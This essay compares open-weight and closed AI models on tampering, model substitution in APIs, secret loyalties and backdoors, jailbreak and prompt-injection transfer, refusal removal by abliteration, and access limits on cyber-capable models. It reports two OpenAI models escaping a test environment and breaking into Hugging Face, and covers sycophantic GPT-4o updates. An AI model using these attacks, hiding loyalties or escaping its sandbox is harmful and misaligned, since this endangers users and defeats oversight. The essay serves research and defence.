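z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

with the sums taken over the reply's tokens. Here s is how surprising the model finds a token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the average surprise to expect at that point, and σ² is the variance of the surprise. A genuine reply should usually score near zero. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one genuine reply in 740 would score above 3.

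The auditor doesn't know what temperature the host uses, so they calculate the scores at many temperatures and keep the temperature that brings the total closest to zero. This mostly cancels out the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, but a few replies from another model should still stand out. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. The limit is set so that the advertised model stays within it at least 95% of the time under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

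The researchers tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. No service set off an alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits. The researchers then mixed in replies from other models to imitate cheating. The table shows how often the test caught this cheating when a service claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, with the host's default settings and replies of up to 400 tokens.

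| Substitute model | 5% of replies replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

This is a strong result for about 16 cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing. Two earlier tests, including one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), caught none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared them. But detection rates for the same substitute differ greatly between the last two rows, so the way a host runs a model can hide a swap. For the last row, sending 400 requests instead of 200 didn't improve detection when 10% of replies were replaced. The researchers also left ten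 services out of their main false-alarm count because those services compressed the weights heavily, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature.

More importantly, the auditor needs the weights of the advertised model. The test can therefore check a company that hosts Qwen, but an ordinary customer can't use it on Claude or GPT. The customer could save replies from a closed service and compare them with later ones, but this would show only that something had changed, which might be a harmless update.

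Random requests are also a poor way to find targeted changes. If a provider altered 0.03% of ordinary traffic, as Anthropic planned for Fable 5, a random sample of 200 requests would have only about a 6% chance of including an affected request. The auditor would have to guess which subject is affected, as someone looking for a backdoor has to guess the trigger.

### Secret loyalties

Some researchers worry about a more ambitious kind of tampering. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed tendency, intentionally instilled in a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. The actor could be a government, a company or an executive at the company that built the model.

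The agenda distinguishes loyalties by when they activate and what they make the model do. With a narrow loyalty, the model might insert a specific flaw into code after receiving a password, which is an ordinary backdoor. With a broad one, the model would look for opportunities in every conversation and decide for itself how to exploit them. In *Secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee adds that such a model would hide its loyalty from attempts to detect it.

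An owner who can secretly edit a service's instructions may still have reason to put a loyalty in the weights, because colleagues would find it harder to notice there than in plain-English instructions they can read. The loyalty would also stay in the model when it is used where its developer doesn't control the instructions, such as on a military network. The agenda raises particular concerns about government use and about models that help build their successors.

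So far, researchers have shown only that narrow loyalties are feasible. Lamerton and Roger, for example, trained Qwen models to secretly favour one politician. The agenda leaves open whether current methods could produce broad loyalties. The closest real example it gives is Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI called this unintended, so it doesn't meet the definition. Uren mentions later Grok answers that rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and wonders how far to trust its answers on matters that affect Musk's interests.

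A filter on the model's output could limit the damage, but the same insider might tamper with the filter. The agenda cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to backdoor a safety filter. It recommends that developers trust nobody with access to training by default, not even executives, and that governments buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from a different supplier.

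Users of open-weight models face these risks too. Alibaba could plant a hidden loyalty in Qwen before publishing it, and inspecting the weights might not reveal it. But unlike with a closed model, outsiders can keep studying the published weights for years, including with methods invented later.

### What limits the owner's power

A company that sells a closed model can lose customers and its reputation, whereas a stranger who uploads a poisoned model can abandon the account and open another. Anthropic dropped its invisible safeguard under public criticism about a day after releasing Fable 5. But the critics knew about the safeguard because the company had disclosed it, and public pressure is much weaker against a change that nobody discloses.

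A large customer can demand a contract that guarantees notice of changes, a fixed version of the model and the right to inspect records. It can sue if the provider breaks these promises, but it first has to find out that the provider broke them. A small customer usually has to accept the standard terms, which may also restrict what the customer can do. Anthropic's terms, for example, ban building competing systems.

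Internal controls do much more to stop a rogue employee than to stop a decision by the company's leadership, since the leadership can change the controls. If several people must approve each change and the company keeps a log, one person can't easily do what somebody did to Grok. Internal controls should also catch mistakes. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's instructions and introduce riskier changes gradually.

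Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. This monitoring may catch attackers, but it also means customers must trust Anthropic with more of their data.

Outside evaluators can have much deeper access than customers. Anthropic gives some evaluators versions of its models that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it lists the UK AI Security Institute and the research group METR among Fable 5's testers. This is better than relying on the company's word alone, although Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. An evaluator's report also covers only the versions the evaluator received. Somebody independent would have to keep checking what is running on the servers to rule out later changes.

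The best argument for closed models is that the developer keeps control of the model. Strangers can't repackage the weights, slip in an adapter or rewrite the chat template, so a customer has to trust one organisation instead of a chain of volunteers. But the developer can lose that control. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-funded government would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. An intruder who could alter the weights instead of copying them might affect every customer.

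### When the service disappears

A closed service can stop working even if its provider is honest. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

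According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find, and argued that this didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

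The US government restored access to Anthropic's models in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the permission covered organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June after the company agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

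This interruption was public, and it cut off customers who depended on the models, including security companies that used them for defence. It is not evidence of whether the models were safe to use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the customers' frustration. They could switch to another model, but would then have to repeat whatever tests they had done on the first one.

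A government could also order a company to stop offering an open-weight model for download, or make the model illegal to use. But a copy that a customer had already downloaded would keep working. This protects the customer from a mistaken order, but it also makes a justified order much less effective.

### A file and a service

A company that downloads a model can compute its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different hash. If the company records the hash when it tests the model, it can check months later that it is still running the same weights. It should also record and check hashes for the chat template, any adapters and the software that runs the model.

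The hash doesn't show that the model is safe. A model that was backdoored or otherwise poisoned before the company downloaded it will stay that way, and its hash will still match. But because the file doesn't change, the company can accumulate evidence about it. It can run one test this month and a better one next year, and other people with the same file can add their results.

A test of a closed service describes the service only at the time of the test. Suppose a company generates 800 programs to check whether a model writes weaker code when the prompt includes the company's name. If the provider changes the model or its instructions the next day, the company would have to repeat the test, but it may never learn of the change. A fixed version number reduces this problem if the provider keeps its promise not to change that version, but the customer has no hash to check. Companies that use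 an open-weight model through a host can at least run a test like *API-TAIL*, or download the model and run it themselves.

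## Flaws nobody planted, and how each kind of model is repaired

A model that nobody has tampered with can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nobody has yet shown how to train a capable model that resists every such attack.

### Why honest developers release vulnerable models

During pretraining, a model picks up a good deal of harmful knowledge from the web. The developer then uses examples to train it to refuse certain requests. These examples cover only some of the ways to phrase a request, so an attacker can jailbreak the model by finding a phrasing the examples don't cover, perhaps by presenting the request as a scene in a film or as a test that the developer has supposedly authorised.

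Prompt injection works because only markers in the text separate a model's instructions from the material it is working on. The model has learned to use these markers, but nothing forces it to. Researchers call it agent hijacking when injected instructions make an agent take harmful actions. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

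The person who jailbreaks a model is often its user, and the harm falls on outsiders or on a company whose public chatbot gives dangerous advice. Prompt injection usually harms the user instead. It is therefore a greater concern for a company choosing a model for its own staff, although many published comparisons concentrate on jailbreaks.

### What the weights add for an attacker

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the probability of a forbidden reply, and keep the changes that raise it. They can also test attacks on their own computer as often as they like. An attacker without the weights mostly has to guess and watch the replies, and the provider of a closed model might notice thousands of suspicious requests and close the account.

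An attacker who has the weights can also remove refusals altogether. A model's refusals depend heavily on one pattern in its internal activity, and an attacker can edit the weights to suppress that pattern. This is how people make the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

Removing refusals changes only the attacker's own copy of a model, so it doesn't affect a company running the original. The company faces a more direct threat from an attacker who knows which open-weight model it uses, because the attacker can test a malicious email on their own copy until it works and then send it once.

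Fine-tuning an open model privately may not protect it from attacks developed on the original. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a method for using a published model to attack secret fine-tuned versions of it. The method finds patterns in the published model's internal activity that predict which attacks will still work after fine-tuning, then searches for attacks with those patterns. A company that sells a closed service could therefore still be exposed if it built the service on open weights.

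### Attacks that carry over to closed models

An attack developed on an open model can also work on a closed one, which researchers call transfer. Zou and others drew attention to this in 2023 with a method that computes a string of characters to add to a harmful request. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), attacks computed on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. A likely reason is that models trained on similar text in similar ways have similar weaknesses.

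Computed strings seem to be much less effective against later closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) presents an improved method whose string, computed on Vicuna, worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method also beat older ones on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, but its success rates there were low.

Other kinds of attack still transfer some of the time. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on an open Qwen model with 14 billion weights worked on average 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.9% on GPT-5.1. Their rate on Llama-3.2-11B, an open model, was 24.0%, lower than on GPT-5.1. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), researchers took 40 attacks that had fully succeeded on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and replayed them on closed models. Seven (17.5%) produced seriously harmful replies from Claude Opus 4.7, though with so few attacks the underlying rate could be anywhere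 from about 9% to 32%. The attacks transferred at high rates to closed models outside the Claude family. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so these figures may not describe their current ones.

The best evidence on prompt injection comes from a contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 open and closed models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.

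Practising on a weak open model therefore seems to be poor preparation for hijacking a strong closed one. But the contestants wrote their attacks through a web page, without using the weights to compute them, so the contest probably understates what a skilled attacker could do. A more robust open model might also be a better practice target. *ContextualJailbreak* recommends larger open models for discovering attacks that transfer widely. Customers can't avoid this risk by choosing a closed model, because attackers can still practise on open ones.

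### What the comparisons measure

An open model can do worse than a closed one in a security test because attackers used its weights, because its developer did less safety training, or because the closed model had outer filters (separate programs that block suspicious requests and replies). Most published comparisons mix at least two of these causes.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the best-known comparison in September 2025, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious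 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 1% against 12%, which would be a moderate problem, or 8% against 96%, which would mean that nearly every attack worked.

CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones, so its results are weak evidence about openness. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights itself, so the tests left out any filters on DeepSeek's own service. The US government also had an interest in the result, which the Commerce Secretary announced with the words "American AI dominates".

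An independent test of a later model suggests that DeepSeek had problems beyond missing filters. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official service. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but with each of three jailbreaks it complied at least 98% of the time in every subject they tested. If the service had filters, they didn't stop these attacks.

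In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models. They attacked each model with 1,024 single messages, and also with longer conversations in which the attacker could start innocently and adapt to the replies. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
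|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, attack success rose from 13.1% to 64.2%, which is a good reason to distrust any safety score based on single messages, for open and closed models alike. But Cisco tested no closed models, so the study can't show that open ones are worse.

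Chang and colleagues attribute the differences within the table mainly to the developers' priorities. Mistral says its model has no moderation mechanisms, and Meta expects the companies that use Llama to add their own safeguards, while Google and OpenAI put more work into safety before release. This explanation is a plausible inference from the developers' documents. Gemma's low figure needs more caution because the model has only 1 billion weights, and a model that small may fail to give harmful help because it can't follow a long conversation.

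The hijacking contest included both open-weight and closed models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of them closed. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight model that scored about as well as Gemini on a science test. The Claude and GPT models resisted attacks best as a group, and the open-weight models were generally less resistant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability. Their co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but the contest hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism by the attackers unlikely.

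By July 2026, at least one Chinese open-weight model was doing much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 against 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. When an automated system devised new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. It also refused most malicious hacking requests, even when they used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

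The remaining gap may partly reflect filters outside the models. In these security tests, CAISI left on the filters that came with the closed models and added none to the open ones, to match how each would normally run. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a closed service and an open model with no added filters, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the weights. A company could also add its own filters to an open model.

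Refusals can also depend on how the tester frames the task. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step as an agent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the UK AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent such work either. The report came out on 23 July 2026, when Kimi K3 was already available but its developer wasn't due to release the weights until 27 July. If the model was still closed when the institutes tested it, open weights can't explain why it didn't refuse.

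Rankings also vary between testers. In July 2026 the security company F5 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 on its index of resistance to attack, compared with 81.13 for a large Qwen model and 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* describes a test by another company, Holistic AI, in which the open-weight MiniMax M2 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT did.

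Safety training probably explains most of the differences between these models. It would explain the strong results of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss, and the weak result of Gemini 2.5 Pro, better than openness does. Filters also contribute an unknown amount. Separating the causes would require testing the same open weights with and without the filters of a good closed service, and also letting attackers use the weights to prepare. None of these studies did that. A company that wants the model most resistant to prompt injection still has reason to choose one of the best closed models, but it should test the exact version it plans to use.

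### Updating a service and replacing a file

When the developer of a closed model improves the model or a filter, every customer of the service can get the change at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After its release, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. People download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have rolled back those copies.

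Rolling back to an earlier version works only if that version lacks the flaw. If every version shares the weakness, as with prompt injection, even the developer of a closed model has to find a new fix.

The developer of an open model also can't repair its derivatives. If Alibaba fixed a flaw in Qwen, the maker of each derivative would have to rebuild it from the new version or find a way to repair the existing derivative. Many of them have probably moved on to other projects.

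An advantage of open weights is that users needn't wait for the developer to respond. A company can put a filter around its own copy on the day it learns of an attack, remove an agent's access to email, or retrain the model, as Hirundo did with Qwen3-Coder. People who misuse models can remove filters, but a company protecting itself has no reason to. However, somebody at the company has to hear about the attack and know what to do.

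The customer of a closed model can restrict an agent's access too, but only the provider can repair the model, and the provider may be slow. One of the jailbreaks that Struppek and colleagues used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a text that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked every time without changes. DeepSeek could have quickly blocked that exact text for every customer on its own service.

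### Why retraining is unlike a software patch

Once a patch adds the missing size check to the messaging app, the app rejects every picture whose stated size is wrong, including ones no attacker has made yet. Programmers sometimes get a patch wrong or block only one of several ways to reach a flaw, but they can usually point to the faulty code and say what the correct code should do.

No single line of code determines which requests a model refuses, so developers usually repair a jailbreak by collecting examples of it and training the model to refuse them. This lowers the probability of a harmful reply to those examples and to inputs that the model treats as similar. But the harmful knowledge is still in the weights, and a different phrasing may still bring it out. Retraining also changes weights that the model uses for other things, so it can make the model refuse harmless requests or behave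 worse in other ways.

Good results against known attacks can therefore be misleading. Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 12 defences by Nasr and others. The defences often blocked nearly all fixed attacks, but attackers who could adapt beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. CAISI similarly found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting known hijacking attacks, could still be hijacked by new ones.

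A patient attacker can succeed even when each attempt is very unlikely to work. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the contestants had more information than most attackers would have. But successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of attacks.

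Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend defences in the system around the model, such as limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides on actions. An assistant that needs a person's approval before it sends or deletes an email can do less damage when an injection succeeds. These defences work for both open and closed models.

### Safeguards that resist tampering

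Since developers can't recall open weights, some researchers try to build in safeguards that survive modification. These safeguards would mainly protect outsiders from people who deliberately remove a model's refusals. They could also help honest companies, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals.

Most of these methods work during training. One, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. Another, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that changes that improve harmful answers point in the opposite direction from changes that improve ordinary ones. An attacker who trains the model to give better harmful answers would then make its ordinary answers worse.

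Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration, which involves no fine-tuning. They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On one set of harmful requests, these are the shares that got harmful help:

| Safeguard | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
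| TAR | 5% | 26% |

The last column favors the attacker because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR. TAR did worse on another set of requests, where a single version raised the success rate from 4% to 30%. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the training, which reduced these attacks' success by 10% to 20%.

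Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got more discouraging results from a broader test, *TamperBench*, which applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They tried 40 settings for each attack and kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the replies complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model, including those with defences, reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

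Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier research. Developers of defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests the best withstand only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though the attacker also needs suitable training data, which may be harder to get.

Filtering the training data has produced the most durable results so far. If the developer removes text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model has much less harmful knowledge for an attacker to extract. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons, and some of the filtered models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. In one of these studies, led by O'Brien, filtering used less than 1% of the computing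 power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

One version of filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss, and public descriptions of such models often leave out details that might explain why. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field from the training data. It hasn't produced durable protection against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Even a model that knows nothing about a subject can answer questions about it when someone supplies a textbook, and an attacker with the weights can connect the model to a search engine.

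Hacking is an especially hard subject to filter because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack a program as to find and fix its flaws. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit one ability without losing the other.

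## The argument that restricting security tools helps only attackers

A model needs much the same knowledge to attack a program as to repair it, so developers who worry about hacking often limit who can use a capable model instead of trying to remove its ability to hack. Critics reply that these limits help only attackers. They argue that attackers will get capable tools anyway, so the limits mostly affect people who follow the rules. Without the limits, they say, those people would use the tools to find and patch flaws in their own software before anyone exploited them.

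Each step of the argument can be partly true. A restriction might stop some attackers and not others, and some software is patched within days while other software is never patched. But for restrictions to help only attackers, they must never hinder attackers or leave defenders better off.

### Encryption and intrusion software

The argument is older than AI. In the 1990s the US government controlled strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and American companies could generally export only weakened versions. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption anyway, because the mathematics was public. Many websites and browsers still supported the weakened versions after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick them into using this export-grade encryption and then break it.

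Something similar nearly happened to security research. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control "intrusion software". Researchers objected that the wording could cover information they had to send abroad to get flaws fixed. In 2017 the group added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo recalls both episodes. She is head of security at Aisle, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. She thinks the encryption rules mainly delayed defenders, and that limits on AI models could do the same.

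The history of restricting encryption is a weaker guide to AI models than it seems. Encryption protects whoever uses it, but a tool that finds flaws can be used to attack other people's software. Restrictions on a leading AI model might also stay effective for longer, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, whereas a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook.

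### The case for restriction

Baloo also makes a good case against her own position. A capable model gives anybody who can question it access to years of expertise. Restricting it does little about government hackers, who already have that expertise. The worry is the much larger group of people who would attack if it were easier. Access controls won't stop the most determined of them, but they make attacks harder, slow the spread of new techniques and give defenders more time.

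The time helps only if someone uses it to fix flaws. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for this purpose in April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the Mythos models. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and let selected organisations use it on important software first.

In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can't withdraw them and have little control over their use. He disputes the claim, made in a letter signed by many technology companies in support of open models, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. For example, a model could help someone quickly turn a biological virus into a weapon, while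 developing a defence takes years. He proposes settling the question by testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

Amodei's company sells closed models and Baloo's sells tools that work with any model, so each has a commercial reason for their view. But they agree that American businesses should not be banned from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposes the ban because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The critics use the same reasoning, and it seems right for this ban.

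### What attackers can already get

If open models could do everything Mythos Preview can, withholding it would achieve very little. Within two days of the announcement, Aisle published a trial that seemed to show they nearly could. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving two of Anthropic's showcase discoveries to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

One discovery was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The code copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. All eight models found this flaw. The other discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD. This flaw depends on how the computer compares very large numbers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem, Kimi K2 identified part of it, and Qwen3-32B described the code as robust.

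The models had a lot of help. Fort gave them only the function that contained the flaw, instead of the whole system, and explained that its input came from the network. For OpenBSD, the prompt also told them to consider the kind of number comparison that was at fault. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had to find the right place among thousands of files. Fort says the trial gives an upper limit on what the tested models would do in a fully autonomous search.

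Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe every time. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20b reported a vulnerability every time, so their success on the broken code is much weaker evidence that they can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

Fort reports a fairer test in *System Over Model*. Aisle wrote a simple scanner that has a cheap model describe each file, look for bugs, and then argue against its own findings. On the full 1,653-line FreeBSD file, GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, GPT-OSS-20b in two and Qwen3-32B in one. In nine runs on the repaired file, the three models raised one false alarm in total. The scanner then went through the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours and found real bugs that nobody had reported, including a memory error about 26 years old.

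This is good evidence that a skilled person with a cheap model can find new flaws. All of Aisle's scanning and testing that weekend cost under $100. But GPT-5.4-nano, the model that scanned the whole kernel, is closed, and people had to sort through its best 30 to 40 findings with help from stronger AI tools. The security company Semgrep got much worse results with a simpler method. When it pointed several models, including leading closed ones, at the files containing the two showcase flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw.

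Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Mythos Preview had written a working attack on FreeBSD, which it split across 15 requests to get round a tight limit on how much data it could send. None of the models in Aisle's trial proposed this method. Several proposed others, but Aisle didn't test whether they would work. So the trial supports the claim that attackers can find many flaws without the best models, but doesn't show whether they can also exploit them.

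The gap narrowed during 2026. Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities through practice. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. This was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, though Fable 5's cybersecurity filters may have lowered its score. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% in April. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 ranked behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested.

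Z.ai was worried enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It gave selected security partners early access and acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. By September, Anthropic was warning that anyone could download GLM-5.3 and alter it. Measured by CyberGym, restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders at most a five-month lead over people using open models. The lead over people using closed models may have been shorter. Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that by May the UK AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, already on general sale, comparable to Mythos.

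### When the rules stop a defender

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the site processed data. The agent then spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and work out, in hours instead of the usual days, what the intruder had touched.

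Hugging Face first tried using leading models through commercial services for its investigation. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to have a capable model ready to run themselves before an incident.

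This is strong evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders. Hugging Face had accounts with the services and an urgent, legitimate need for them, but still couldn't use them. It is much weaker evidence that attackers get the tools anyway, because no criminal had got round a restriction to obtain the models behind the intrusion. OpenAI later announced that the intruders were two of its own models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information that would help them pass the tests (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

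Hugging Face says the incident isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Better ways of verifying defenders might have solved its problem without giving everyone the same freedom. But a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait several days for a provider to approve its application.

Selective access can also favour large companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, points out that Glasswing grew from 50 organisations to 200, and that large, well-known companies got most of the early places. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is less likely to be included. Baloo thinks they stand to gain most, since AI could make up for specialists they can't afford to hire.

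However, counting organisations overstates how much protection people lose. If a browser maker gets access and fixes its browser, hundreds of millions of users benefit without having the model. Access has also become more orderly. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into one scheme with three levels of access.

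### How many flaws get fixed

Firefox is the best example to support the claim that defenders patch what they find. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla, the browser's maker, as saying that one April release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla had a security team and a direct partnership with Anthropic, and it could send the update to its users quickly.

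Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

The figures for open-source software are much worse. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that Claude models have found in other people's programs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked fixed as of 2 November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to the programs' maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

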